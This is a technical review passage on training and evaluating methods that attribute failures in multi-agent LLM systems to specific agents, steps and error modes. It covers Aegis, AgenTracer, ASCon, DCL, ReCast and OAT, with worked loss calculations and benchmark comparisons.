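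Xu and Gao provide direct evidence that injected mistakes are also worded differently from natural ones. They took 468 failures from AFTraj, which contains both injected and natural failures, all from general agent tasks. One simple classifier used only the words of a single step at a time. A second ignored content and used features such as the step's position, its length and the agent role that produced it. On injected failures, the word classifier found the faulty step in 64.2% of runs, compared with 44.6% for the second classifier. On natural failures, the word classifier found it in 58.1% of runs and the second in 63.1%. The wording of a single step therefore helped to identify injected mistakes but gave no advantage over the other features on natural ones. A model trained on injected failures could learn to recognise that wording, so its scores on natural failures are the better test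 of whether the training worked.

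## What do supervised and reinforcement training achieve?

Training on injected failures makes a model much better at diagnosing other injected failures, but helps less with natural ones. Kong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters, on the Aegis collection. Supervised training raised its micro-F1 for naming faulty agents from 35.8 to 76.5 on Aegis's own test runs, but only from 49.9 to 51.1 on Who&When, whose failures are natural.

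### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning further trains an existing language model on inputs paired with correct outputs. Kong and colleagues kept Aegis-Bench for testing and used about 7,100 of the other Aegis runs for training. The prompt tells the model to act as a quality-assurance analyst, defines the 14 error modes and includes the full trace. The model must answer only in JSON, a standard text format for data, by listing each faulty agent with the code of its error mode, or by returning an empty list if it finds no errors.

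For the museum run with the injected wrong year, the target output lists the researcher with the code for disobeying the task specification. Training makes this exact text more probable. If x is the prompt and o₁, o₂, … are the tokens of the target output, the loss is:

L = −Σₜ log p(oₜ | x, o₁, …, oₜ₋₁)

The sum covers only the output, so the model doesn't have to learn to predict the trace. Suppose the agent's name and the error code are one token each, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1. Together they add −ln 0.5 − ln 0.1 ≈ 3.0 to the loss. If training raises the code's probability to 0.5, their contribution falls to about 1.4.

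The target contains no explanation, so the model learns to answer without reasoning. A developer gets a name and a code but no argument to check. The loss is also lowest for one exact wording, so if two agents erred and the model lists them in the opposite order, the answer is penalised as a mistake. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because a program can score the content of whatever answer the model writes.

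### How Aegis rewards an answer

The scoring program extracts pairs of agents and error modes from the answer and compares them with the label. Invalid JSON gets a fixed negative reward. For a valid answer, the program adds up the following terms:

- a small bonus for the valid format
- full credit for each pair that is in the label
- partial credit for a pair with only the agent or only the error mode right, which each labelled agent and mode can earn just once
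- a penalty for each pair that earns no credit
- further penalties for repeating an agent or error mode, and for listing more than twice as many pairs as the label contains.

It then divides the total by the highest possible score, which is the number of labelled pairs times the full credit, plus the bonus. A perfect answer therefore gets a reward of 1, however many errors the run contains.

Kong and colleagues don't give the coefficients, so the ones in this example are illustrative. Suppose an exact pair adds 1, partial credit adds 0.3 and the format bonus adds 0.1, while a false accusation subtracts 0.2 and each repetition subtracts 0.1. In the museum run, the manipulator made the researcher disobey the task specification and the verifier skip its check. The label contains two pairs, so the highest possible score is 2.1.

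Answer A names the researcher for disobeying the specification and the verifier for checking incorrectly. Answer B names the researcher and the calculator, both for inconsistent reasoning.

| Term | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid format | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Researcher | +1.0 (agent and mode right) | +0.3 (agent right) |
| Other agent | +0.3 (verifier: agent right) | −0.2 (calculator: both wrong) |
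| Repeated error mode | 0 | −0.1 |
| Total | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Reward (total ÷ 2.1) | 0.67 | 0.05 |

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) uses these rewards to train the model. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the training program compares each reward Rᵢ with the others in the group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + 0.000001)

If the model gives answer A once and answer B three times, the mean reward is 0.20. The advantage Aᵢ is +1.73 for answer A and −0.58 for each copy of answer B. Training then makes answer A more likely and answer B less likely, but limits how far each update can change the model. A small penalty also keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

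If every answer in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that run. Partial credit makes this less common. Suppose the model gives a fully correct answer 5% of the time and writes eight answers per run. With an all-or-nothing reward, all eight would earn zero in about 66% of groups (0.95⁸). With partial credit, the model can still learn that one answer is better than another when neither is fully correct.

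### Scores on injected and natural failures

Kong and colleagues measured how well models identified the faulty agent, the error mode, and the two as a pair. They scored each task by micro-F1 and by macro-F1, which gives rare classes as much weight as common ones. Across the 12 scores on Aegis-Bench and Who&When, Qwen2.5-14B averaged 13.99 before training, 26.51 after supervised training and 18.41 after reinforcement training with GRPO. OpenAI's o3, the best model without this training, averaged 20.24.

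The trained model's lead over o3 comes entirely from Aegis-Bench. On the six Aegis-Bench scores, the supervised version averaged 34.4, compared with 18.8 for o3. On the six Who&When scores, o3 averaged 21.8, compared with 18.6 for the supervised version and 17.7 for the GRPO version.

Other Qwen models showed the same contrast in agent-level micro-F1:

| Model | Aegis-Bench, untrained | Supervised | GRPO | Who&When, untrained | Supervised | GRPO |
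|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.6 | 60.0 | 35.4 | 40.9 | 43.5 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.8 | 76.5 | 49.7 | 49.9 | 51.1 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3-8B without reasoning | 21.3 | 64.8 | 45.9 | 27.8 | 45.5 | 50.9 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 34.6 | not tested | 36.1 | 37.9 | not tested | 53.1 |

Wherever Kong and colleagues tried both methods, supervised training did better on Aegis-Bench and GRPO did better on Who&When. The difference is large on Aegis-Bench, the in-domain benchmark. The evidence that GRPO transfers better is weaker, because the published F1 scores don't match the published precision and recall. For Qwen2.5-14B on Who&When, the published F1 is 51.1 after supervised training and 54.4 after GRPO, but calculating it from precision and recall gives 49.7 and 50.2, which would reduce GRPO's advantage from 3.3 points to 0.5.

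GRPO seems to have mainly reduced false positives, as one might expect from a reward that penalises them. Precision on Who&When rose from 55.2% to 65.8%, while recall rose only from 39.6% to 40.6%, or about two more of the 184 labelled agents. After supervised training, the model's recall was slightly higher, at 42.8%.

Some of the gains may come from better-formatted answers. Early in GRPO training, the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B earned low rewards because its long reasoning left too little space for its answer, but it soon learned to finish within the limit. Asking the untrained open models to reason step by step lowered their scores, often because they no longer produced valid JSON. After GRPO, the same request raised scores. Better formatting can't easily explain why the reasoning model gained 15 points on Who&When but less than 2 on Aegis-Bench, since it should have helped on both.

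### What models learn from synthetic runs

The clearest sign that supervised training teaches features of the synthetic data is how scores changed as training continued. Performance kept improving on Aegis-Bench with each epoch, or pass through the training data, but peaked on Who&When after two epochs and then declined. Kong and colleagues conclude that the model had begun to fit the style of the synthetic runs. They trained their final models for two epochs partly because of this result, so their Who&When scores are slightly optimistic. A developer with a new kind of multi-agent team may have no labelled natural failures to show when to stop training.

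The manipulator's instructions suggest what that style may include. To create a loss of conversation history, for example, the manipulator is instructed to make the agent act as though it has amnesia. Real agents rarely forget so completely. A model trained on thousands of such interventions could learn to recognise exaggerated mistakes without getting much better at noticing subtle ones. In tests by Xu and Gao, judges fine-tuned on another set of injected errors scored nearly 100%, but lost 31 to 99 points when task-related text followed the error.

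Supervised training also failed to help with errors injected into runs from Magentic-One and SmolAgents. The trained model did slightly worse on these runs than its untrained version, while the GRPO model's performance stayed stable. Kong and colleagues suggest that supervised training may have made the model too specialised. These frameworks supplied less than a tenth of the Aegis runs, so the model had seen relatively few traces like theirs. The same manipulator had corrupted these runs, so recognising its style was apparently not enough when the traces looked different. This matters in practice because many working teams rely on tools, as these two frameworks do.

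Kong and colleagues argue that the skill does transfer, because models that name agents well on Aegis-Bench also tend to do so on Who&When, with a correlation of 0.71. However, five of the 24 models are versions of a small contrastive model that score very low on both benchmarks, and without them the correlation falls to about 0.37. Most of the remaining models were not trained on Aegis, so even this weaker correlation may reflect general ability.

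A more varied collection might reduce the problem, but there are too few natural failures to train on. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) therefore used injected errors in maths problems to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model that estimates how likely each step is to be the decisive error. The 4,000 training runs are balanced across error locations, so the model can't improve its score just by favouring the start or end of a trace, but it could still learn the wording of injected errors.

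### Why the agent is easier to name than the error mode

After supervised training, Qwen2.5-14B had a micro-F1 of 76.5 on Aegis-Bench for identifying faulty agents, but only 27.5 for identifying error modes. It would probably have scored higher on error modes by reporting all 14 of them for every run. On Who&When, supervised training raised its error-mode score from 1.6 to 9.9, barely above the 8.7 that Kong and colleagues report for random guessing. With GRPO, the score was only 4.2.

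This is partly because a team has fewer agents than there are error modes. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) counts an average of 3.6 agents in Who&When's algorithm-generated runs and 5.7 in its hand-crafted ones. An agent also acts at several steps, so a judge can name the right agent even if it is wrong about what the agent did. In the paper's tests on the hand-crafted runs, GPT-4o named the right agent 59.8% of the time and the right step 6.9%.

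In one case study from Kong and colleagues, a ticket-pricing agent supplied the wrong prices, which led a budgeting agent to conclude that an annual pass would cost more when it was cheaper. The Aegis model correctly attributed the failure to the pricing agent, but the reason it gave was that the agent had stopped early and skipped a verification step. Kong and colleagues count this as a correct diagnosis, although they themselves attribute the failure to the wrong prices. A developer who relied on the model's reason might add a final check without correcting the source of the prices.

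The categories make the problem worse. A verifier that approves a figure after glancing at it could have skipped the check or performed it badly, which are separate error modes. No mode covers a simple factual error. In another Who&When run, an agent assumed that a mile contains 20 city blocks, which is wrong for Chicago, and all four models in the case study missed this. Kong and colleagues used Gemini-2.5-Flash to turn the experts' written explanations in Who&When into error modes, and it had to choose the closest of the 14 even when none fitted. Some of the low scores may therefore reflect doubtful labels.

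Naming both the agent and the error mode is even harder. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) tested its method, AgentLocate, on Aegis-Bench with several small models. With two of them, AgentLocate named the right agent in more than half of the runs on average, but its advantage over other methods shrank when it also had to name the error mode.

Qiao and colleagues also trained models to check one hypothesis at a time, as VerifyMAS does, instead of producing an error code. In some training examples, the hypothesis is an error from the label, and the correct answer names the agent responsible. In others, it is an error missing from the label, such as one that the trace clearly contradicts or one that resembles the labelled error but lacks enough evidence.

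To test whether this skill extends to new errors, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on ten error modes and tested it on the other four. Ordinary supervised training lowered its micro-F1 on those four from 30.6 to 12.9, even though the prompt defined them, presumably because the model had learned to answer with one of the ten familiar codes. With the hypothesis method, training raised the score from 37.0 to 40.1. However, if every test run contains at least one of the four modes, reporting all four every time would score at least 40. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that ordinary training harms generalisation than that the hypothesis method diagnoses new errors well.

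The gains on natural failures were small. On Who&When, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with hypotheses had an error-mode micro-F1 of 14.9, compared with 6.8 after ordinary supervised training. But the same model scored 13.3 when it checked the hypotheses without any training, so most of the improvement came from asking about one error at a time.

### How AgenTracer-8B learns to find the step

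The labels in *AgenTracer* include the step, unlike the Aegis labels, and the paper uses them to train Qwen3-8B. The resulting model, AgenTracer-8B, writes out its reasoning and then names one agent and one step.

If either part is missing or in the wrong format, the reward is zero. Otherwise, for a labelled step t* and a predicted step t̂, it is:

R = λ · exp(−(t̂ − t*)² / 2σ²) + (1 − λ) · a

Here a is 1 if the agent is right and 0 if it is wrong. The weight λ is 0.5, so the agent and the step count equally. The value of σ, which sets how quickly credit falls with distance from the labelled step, is 1. If the label for the museum run is the researcher at step 2, four possible answers earn these rewards:

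| Answer | Credit for the step | Credit for the agent | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher, step 2 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Researcher, step 3 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Orchestrator, step 1 | 0.61 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Verifier, step 4 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.07 |

The partial credit lets the model learn from near misses, but it depends on how close a step is to the correct one, not on whether that step helped cause the failure. Blaming the orchestrator's sound plan earns more than four times as much as blaming the verifier's missing check, which was a real fault. The credit also shrinks so quickly that a prediction three steps away earns less than 0.01 for the step. In a trace of 50 steps, most wrong steps by the right agent therefore earn almost exactly 0.5.

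AgenTracer-8B writes eight answers per trace during training, and a modified form of GRPO compares their rewards. This version has no penalty for moving away from the original model, and it allows larger updates early in training than later. The published formula for the advantage subtracts the highest reward in the group instead of the mean, which may be a misprint. If it isn't, the best answer in each group has an advantage of zero, and the model learns only by making worse answers less likely.

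On Who&When, without the correct answer to the task, AgenTracer-8B did far better than its untrained version. The table also includes the untrained Claude Opus 5, which Bakish and colleagues tested with the all-at-once prompt:

| Model | Agent, algorithm-generated | Step, algorithm-generated | Agent, hand-crafted | Step, hand-crafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 60.3% | 5.6% | 39.5% | 3.5% |
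| AgenTracer-8B | 63.7% | 37.3% | 63.8% | 20.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.1% | 29.5% | 53.4% | 6.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.1% | 38.8% | 50.0% | 19.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.2% | 46.4% | 50.0% | 22.4% |

Training increased the number of correctly identified steps from 7 to 47 in the 126 algorithm-generated runs and from 2 to 12 in the 58 hand-crafted ones. Unlike most of the gains from Aegis, this is a substantial gain on natural failures. The step labels and the training runs that failed without an injected error may each have helped.

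But Qwen3-8B may have learned more than how to diagnose failures. Before training, it found the step in 5.6% of the algorithm-generated runs, while random guessing would find it in about 12%, so it may have been miscounting the steps. Weng and colleagues found that numbering the steps greatly improved another model's accuracy. Rewarding exact step numbers could have taught Qwen3-8B to count them. AgenTracer's training tasks also include questions from GAIA, which supplied questions for Who&When, so the model may have already seen some of the questions, though the Who&When traces were new to it.

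AgenTracer-8B does not consistently surpass larger models, although *AgenTracer* claims that it does. When no model was given the task's correct answer, DeepSeek-R1 identified the right agent more often than AgenTracer-8B in the algorithm-generated runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 identified the right step more often. On the hand-crafted runs, AgenTracer-8B found the right step in only one more run than Claude Sonnet 4. The paper's ICLR 2026 abstract reports that the accuracy of leading reasoning models is generally below 10%, but several models in the paper's own comparison did much better.

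On test runs from its own collection, AgenTracer-8B's step-level accuracy exceeded Claude Sonnet 4's by 7.8 points on coding, 11.6 on maths and 5.8 on general agent tasks. But on Who&When, it was 1.5 points behind on one subset and 1.7 ahead on the other.

Systems not trained for this task have since overtaken AgenTracer-8B at finding the step. Opus 5 does better on both parts of Who&When with a plain prompt. *FALAT*, which searches through the dependencies between steps, found the right step in 46.0% of the algorithm-generated runs and 29.1% of the hand-crafted ones. AgenTracer-8B still named the right agent in more of the hand-crafted runs than Opus 5 did. Its 8 billion parameters also make it cheap to run, so a team that diagnoses many failures a day might accept slightly lower accuracy.

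### Later comparisons of trained models

Attribution models can be much smaller than AgenTracer-8B. *ASCon* turns each step into a vector of numbers that represents its meaning, then trains a network of fewer than 10 million parameters to score the steps and agents. The network adjusts each step's vector using the steps before it and, separately, the steps after it. Earlier steps help to show whether an action was wrong, and later steps show its consequences. The network then combines each agent's step vectors into one vector for that agent, which it uses to update the step vectors. For the museum run, it would score the researcher's figure at step 2 using the user's question, the neighbouring messages and the researcher's other work.

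ASCon was much more accurate than its competitors on an extended version of AgenTracer's collection, TracerTraj, but not on Who&When:

| Method | Kind of model | Agent, TracerTraj | Step, TracerTraj | Agent, Who&When | Step, Who&When |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCon | Small, supervised | 81.0% | 63.3% | 45.7% | 20.1% |
| StepFinder | Small, supervised | 75.2% | 52.7% | 42.9% | 19.0% |
| Qwen-SFT | 14B, supervised | 57.6% | 31.5% | 50.0% | 27.2% |
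| AgenTracer | 8B, reinforcement | 62.7% | 22.4% | 50.0% | 26.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Large, untrained | 54.3% | 32.7% | 58.7% | 22.3% |

The two small models lost about two-thirds of their step-level accuracy when tested on Who&When. Qwen-SFT, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, lost much less, so supervised training doesn't always transfer as badly as it did in the small models. The larger model's general knowledge of language may have helped it with unfamiliar traces. On Who&When, both trained language models identified more of the faulty steps than DeepSeek-V4-Pro did, but fewer of the responsible agents.

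AgenTracer's scores in this table are lower than its published ones, which combine to about 64% for agents and 32% for steps when it isn't given the task's correct answer. The reason is unclear, but the two papers may have used different versions of the model. AgenTracer was not publicly available, so *StepFinder* couldn't run it. Based on AgenTracer's published scores, it was more accurate than StepFinder on the algorithm-generated runs and less accurate on the hand-crafted ones.

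*ASCon* includes a second test of supervised training on Aegis. The trained model had an agent-level micro-F1 of 86.6 on Aegis-Bench but only 31.8 on Who&When, where all four untrained models scored between 46.0 and 50.6. Kong and colleagues reported better transfer, but the two papers' scores aren't directly comparable, since GPT-4o-mini scored 65.3 on Aegis-Bench in *ASCon* and 38.5 in their paper. In both papers, training greatly improved scores on injected failures but gave little or no advantage on natural ones.

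A small trained model may be more useful for helping a larger model than on its own. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro received ASCon's scores for the agents and steps with the trace, its accuracy on Who&When rose from 22.3% to 43.5% at the step level and from 58.7% to 67.4% at the agent level. ASCon alone found the step in only 20.1% of the runs, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro can't simply have copied ASCon's top-scoring step. It may have used the scores to select which steps to examine. It may also have benefited from seeing explicit step numbers. A test with the same numbers but random scores could rule that out.

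## What can be learned by comparing failed runs with successful ones?

A mistake may be easier to recognise next to a correct version of the same step. Fault injection supplies such pairs, because every injected failure begins as a successful run. Kong and colleagues used these pairs in Aegis for contrastive training, which moves the vectors of matching examples closer together and those of non-matching examples farther apart. Ordinary use also produces successful runs, and nobody has to search them for errors.

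### Aegis's contrastive model

Their model, Disentangled Contrastive Learning (DCL), treats a run as a bag of turns. The label applies to the whole bag, since Aegis labels don't include the step. The model therefore has to work out for itself which turns earned the label:

1. A small text encoder turns each message into a vector, hₜ.
2. An attention mechanism gives each turn a weight, αₜ. The weighted sum of the vectors represents the whole run, and the three turns with the highest weights serve as evidence.
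3. The model compares the turns with two sets of prototypes, one for agents and one for error modes. A prototype starts as the encoded text of a definition and changes during training. The comparison gives each agent and each error mode a probability.
4. The model combines the two probabilities into one for each pair, such as "the researcher disobeyed the task specification".

In the museum run, the attention mechanism should give most weight to the turn where the researcher gives the figure of 4.1 million. That turn's vector should then lie close to the prototypes for a researcher and for disobeying the specification.

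Training minimises the sum of three losses:

L = 1.0 · L(classification) + 0.4 · L(contrast) + 0.6 · L(consistency)

The classification loss penalises wrong probabilities for agents, error modes and pairs. The contrastive loss shapes the vectors. For an evidence turn t and a matching example p, it is:

−log [ exp(sim(hₜ, hₚ) / 0.07) / Σₐ exp(sim(hₜ, hₐ) / 0.07) ]

Here sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, and the sum covers the other examples in the batch. Suppose the batch holds one matching and one non-matching prototype. If the turn's similarity is 0.8 to the matching prototype and 0.6 to the other, the loss is about 0.06. If the similarities are swapped, it is about 2.9. Dividing the similarities by 0.07 makes the loss sensitive to even small differences between them.

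Kong and colleagues describe the corresponding turn from the successful run as the main matching example. This is an odd choice, because it trains the model to represent "4.1 million" and "4.6 million" as similar when the aim is to tell them apart. It also requires the two runs to line up, and they may not after an injected error has changed the conversation. The paper's pseudocode lists only the prototypes as matching examples, so it is unclear how much, if anything, the model learns from the successful runs.

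### When a pair is likelier than its parts

The consistency loss enforces a rule of probability. The researcher can't be more likely to have disobeyed the specification than to have made any error, and the pair can't be more likely than the error mode either. For each pair, the penalty is:

max(0, p(pair) − min(p(agent), p(error mode)))²

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the researcher agent, 0.3 to the error mode "disobeying the specification", and 0.5 to the pair. The pair's probability exceeds the smaller of the other two by 0.2, so the penalty is 0.2 squared, or 0.04. If the pair's probability were 0.7, the penalty would be 0.16, and at 0.3 or below it would be zero. The loss averages these penalties over all possible pairs. Training can reduce it by lowering the pair's probability or raising the error mode's.

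If the model multiplied the two probabilities, it would get 0.18 and could never break the rule. The penalty matters because the model can also use a learned combination, which can break the rule.

Removing the consistency loss cut pair micro-F1 on Aegis-Bench from 8.3 to 2.9, one of the two largest drops in the study's tests of the model's parts. None of the reported tests removes the contrastive loss by itself, so they don't show how much contrastive training contributes to the model's performance.

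| Micro-F1 | Agent, Aegis-Bench | Error mode, Aegis-Bench | Pair, Aegis-Bench | Agent, Who&When | Error mode, Who&When | Pair, Who&When |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCL | 22.9 | 24.7 | 8.3 | 8.4 | 14.7 | 1.6 |
| DCL without consistency loss | 14.5 | 23.5 | 2.9 | 6.3 | 11.8 | 0.5 |
| DCL without text-based prototypes | 13.7 | 22.7 | 5.4 | 8.0 | 11.0 | 1.1 |
| Best proprietary score | 42.0 | 23.5 | 7.9 | 55.6 | 14.9 | 7.4 |

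DCL averaged 12.61 across the study's 12 scores, compared with 4.08 for random guessing. Every proprietary model averaged more than 15, but DCL does well for a model with only 23 to 35 million parameters. Its pair score on Aegis-Bench was 8.33, slightly above o3's 7.86, the highest among the proprietary models tested. That lead is too small to mean much because DCL's score had a standard deviation of 1.84 over three training runs.

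On Who&When, DCL's error-mode score is 14.7, only slightly above the 13.3 that naming all 14 modes every time would score. DCL's error-mode scores do look strong next to those of the proprietary models.

### Why agent prototypes transfer poorly

DCL's agent score fell from 22.9 on Aegis-Bench to 8.4 on Who&When. Randomly picking one of the agents in each Who&When run would be right about 24% of the time, so DCL did worse than chance on that benchmark.

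The likely reason is that each agent prototype represents a role. Aegis contains many debaters, solvers and critics. In most Who&When runs, CaptainAgent created a team to suit the question, with members such as a ticket-pricing expert or a geography expert. A prototype trained on critics is little help in judging whether a ticket-pricing expert caused the failure. Error modes are less affected because both benchmarks use the same 14.

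Starting the prototypes from written definitions raised the agent score by nine points on Aegis-Bench but by less than half a point on Who&When. The gain on Who&When was small even though definitions should help with new roles, since an encoder can place "pricing expert" near related words. Kong and colleagues note that the rarer roles differ between the two datasets. ASCon represents each agent through its own steps instead of using fixed roles, but it also transferred poorly.

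### Ranking suspects with ReCast

ReCast, the method from Jin and colleagues, learns to rank steps and does not classify agents. It starts from a language model's hidden states, the vectors the model computes as it processes text. These vectors alone don't separate faulty steps well from other steps. In the algorithm-generated part of Who&When, the average last-layer vector of the step labelled as faulty had a cosine similarity of 0.90 with that of the step just before it. ReCast's training reduced this similarity to 0.41.

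ReCast runs the trace through Qwen3.5-27B once, without generating text or changing the model's parameters. It takes hidden states from eight of the model's 64 layers, chosen by how well each layer separates faulty steps from others in the training data. It then describes each step in two ways, by the pattern of its hidden states and by their difference from the average over all steps of successful runs. A small network processes the descriptions of the whole run forward and backward and scores each step.

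Three losses train this network:

- **Ranking** turns the scores of a run's steps into probabilities and penalises a low probability for the labelled step. If step 2 of the museum run scores 2.0, step 4 scores 1.5 and the other four score 0, step 2 has a probability of 0.47. Raising its score to 3.0 increases this to 0.70.
- **Root-cause contrast** uses two slightly altered copies of each run, with some values masked and some noise added. It pulls the labelled step towards its own copy and pushes it away from the steps in the batch that aren't labelled as root causes, including all the steps of successful runs.
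- **Non-root contrast** does the same for one or two steps before the labelled one, pushing them away from it. They are the latest earlier step and the one that the network scores highest, which is the likeliest false alarm.

Jin and colleagues built a training set called ReCast-2K from 1,044 successful and 1,496 failed runs by CaptainAgent and Magentic-One teams. The failures are natural, so the network can't learn to find errors by recognising a manipulator's wording. But they don't come with a known faulty step, as injected failures do. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 each chose the step it judged to have caused each failure. At least two chose the same step in 1,112 runs, and people reviewed the other 384. About three-quarters of the labels therefore come from model votes, and the models may share a bias towards conspicuous mistakes.

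| Benchmark | ReCast, step-level accuracy | Best other method in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, algorithm-generated | 45.4% | 39.8% (CHIEF) |
| Who&When, hand-crafted | 33.3% | 24.1% (CHIEF) |
| TraceElephant, CaptainAgent | 35.7% | 31.0% (ASCon) |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | 27.0% | 25.9% (ASCon) |
| AFTraj | 84.0% | 83.0% (ASCon) |
| Who&When Pro, text | 91.4% | 82.7% (ASCon) |

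ReCast came first on all six. Its scores were highest on AFTraj and Who&When Pro, where it trained on other runs from the same benchmark and many or all of the failures are injected. On Who&When and TraceElephant, it trained on ReCast-2K, which comes from the same two kinds of team and draws on the same question sets. These are good results on natural failures, but they don't test how ReCast would handle an unfamiliar kind of team. On the algorithm-generated runs, its accuracy is also almost identical to the 45.2% that GPT-5.5, one of its labellers, reached by reading the trace, so ReCast may have learned to reproduce its labellers' judgement at lower cost.

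Contrastive training accounts for a modest part of ReCast's accuracy. With the ranking loss alone, ReCast found the step that caused the failure in 37.7% of the Who&When runs, compared with 41.6% for the full version, a difference of about seven runs in 182. Removing the description based on deviation from successful runs lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, which is within the variation between training runs. Successful runs still supplied contrasting examples in that test, so their total contribution is unknown.

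A ranking can be useful even when its top-ranked step is wrong. In the hand-crafted runs, ReCast placed the labelled step among its top five in 57.5% of cases. Those traces average about 52 steps, so a developer who checked those five first would often save a lot of reading.

### Training only on successes

*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* presents OAT, a method that trains only on successful runs. OAT learns how these runs normally unfold and treats departures from that pattern as suspicious. Qwen3.5-27B produced 103 successful runs on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark in which a single agent uses external tools. OAT trained on about 80% of them and used the rest for calibration.

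OAT also represents each step by a language model's hidden state, compressed to 64 numbers. It treats the run as a continuous path that starts at the user's question, and it learns an equation for how the path moves:

z(u) = z(0) + ∫₀ᵘ f(v, z(v)) (dX/dv) dv

Here u goes from 0 at the question to 1 at the last step, z is OAT's internal state, and f is a small neural network. X is a smooth curve through the run's actual steps, so dX/dv gives the model the run's direction. Direction matters because successful agents can take different routes to the same goal. A gate weakens signals that differ from those in the training runs.

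From z, OAT reconstructs what each step's vector should be. The suspicion score is the squared distance between the actual and the reconstructed vector:

eₜ = ‖hₜ − ĥₜ‖²

If each step were represented by two numbers instead of 64, a step at (1.5, 2) that OAT reconstructs as (1, 2) would score 0.25, and a step at (3, 1) with the same reconstruction would score 5. OAT flags either the three highest-scoring steps or every step that scores above a threshold. The threshold is set so that 80% of the steps in the held-out successful runs fall below it. About one in five normal steps is therefore flagged, which means about four false alarms in a successful run of 20 steps.

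The study's team labelled 88 failed MCP-Atlas runs by hand, marking every uncorrected error that contributed to the failure. A marked step need not be a decisive error. OAT was then tested on these runs and, without retraining, on Who&When:

| Method | Precision, MCP-Atlas | Recall, MCP-Atlas | Precision, Who&When | Recall, Who&When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAT, three steps | 32.1% | 70.6% | 15.0% | 45.1% |
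| OAT, threshold | 44.3% | 48.4% | 18.4% | 33.0% |
| Isolation forest | 31.4% | 69.1% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 21.7% | 18.3% | 11.1% | 27.5% |
| One random step | 28.4% | 24.6% | 13.7% | 13.7% |

OAT beat GPT-5 on every measure, but GPT-5's precision was below chance on both datasets. The prompt didn't number the steps in the trace, so GPT-5's precision may have been low partly because it miscounted them.

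The random rule names only one step, so comparing it with the three-step version of OAT also overstates OAT's advantage. Naming three random steps wouldn't change the expected precision, but it could triple the recall, to as much as 74% on MCP-Atlas and 41% on Who&When. The threshold version's 44.3% precision is better evidence that OAT detects something, because it is well above chance. Isolation forest, an older technique that scores each step separately, nearly matched the three-step version, so modelling how a run unfolds added little to that version's results.

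Who&When traces look different from the training runs, so OAT first adjusts their vectors to match the overall spread and correlations of the training vectors. The adjustment uses no labels, but it needs a collection of traces from the new system. When the adjustment was estimated without the runs under test, OAT did worse and performed about as well as GPT-5.

Two other groups reran OAT and counted only its top-scoring step. Jin and colleagues trained it on the successful runs in ReCast-2K, which resemble Who&When much more closely than MCP-Atlas does. It found the labelled step in 9.7% of Who&When's algorithm-generated runs and 5.2% of its hand-crafted ones, no better than random choice. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* reports 16.7% and 10.1% with a smaller language model. OAT clearly beat chance in Jin and colleagues' tests on AFTraj and on TraceElephant's Magentic-One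 runs, so the idea has some merit, but it is unreliable for identifying a single step.

### Unusual steps and wrong steps

OAT's paper acknowledges that an anomaly need not be a cause. An agent that finds a clever new approach may look abnormal. A wrong figure may look normal if its format is right, as with the museum researcher's "4.1 million", which looks much like the "4.6 million" of a successful run. The verifier's missing check could look normal too, because verifiers also skip checks in runs that succeed.

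In one MCP-Atlas run, the agent had to find a crime record in a local file. It failed to identify the right tool at step 1, but OAT gave that step a low score and gave a high score to step 11, where the agent said it couldn't open the file. In another run, the agent failed to look up the oldest hospital in the United States and invented an answer at step 7. OAT scored that step highest and the final answer built on it lower, which is what a developer would want.

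The paper also argues that OAT tends to locate where failures begin, because its earliest flag came at or before the labelled error in 68% of the Who&When runs. That is weak evidence, since a rule that always flagged step 1 would reach 100%. Failures by omission are also hard to locate by comparison with successful runs. Naagarajan and Streif also scored steps by their distance from successful runs, and when the agent had given up, their method did no better than always naming the last step.

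*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* attributes part of the problem to what it calls downstream contamination. After a mistake, later steps work from corrupted information and may produce error messages and failed retries, which look more abnormal than the mistake itself. A model trained only on successes has never seen this happen. The paper's own method, SOAP, learns from failed runs whose faulty steps nobody has labelled. It assumes that most steps even in a failed run are ordinary, finds the main patterns in their hidden states, and gives a high score S to steps that fit a chosen set of patterns poorly. It then passes suspicion backwards:

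new score of step i = Sᵢ + γBᵢ

Bᵢ is the average score of the later steps, weighted by the language model's attention to step i when it reads them. Suppose the museum researcher's step scores 1.0 and the final answer scores 1.3. The later steps that use the researcher's figure average 1.1. With γ = 0.5, the researcher's score rises to 1.55, while the final answer's score stays at 1.3 because no steps follow it.

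With Qwen3.5-9B, SOAP found the step that caused the failure in 47.6% of its algorithm-generated test runs and 34.5% of its hand-crafted ones. It used only half of Who&When for testing, so the 34.5% is ten of 29 runs. It also used labelled runs to choose γ and other settings, so a developer would still need some step labels.

### What each method needs from a developer

| Method | Successful runs | Failed runs | Labels for training or tuning | Output |
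|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCL | The original of each injected failure | About 7,100 | Agents and error modes | Agents and error modes |
| ReCast | 1,044 | 1,496 | The faulty step | A ranking of steps |
| OAT | 103 | None | Success of the whole run | Suspicious steps |
| SOAP | None | 30% of each test collection | The faulty step in a further 20% | A ranking of steps |

OAT's data are by far the easiest to collect. But a team of agents that rarely succeeds may not produce enough successful runs, and someone still has to confirm that each run succeeded.

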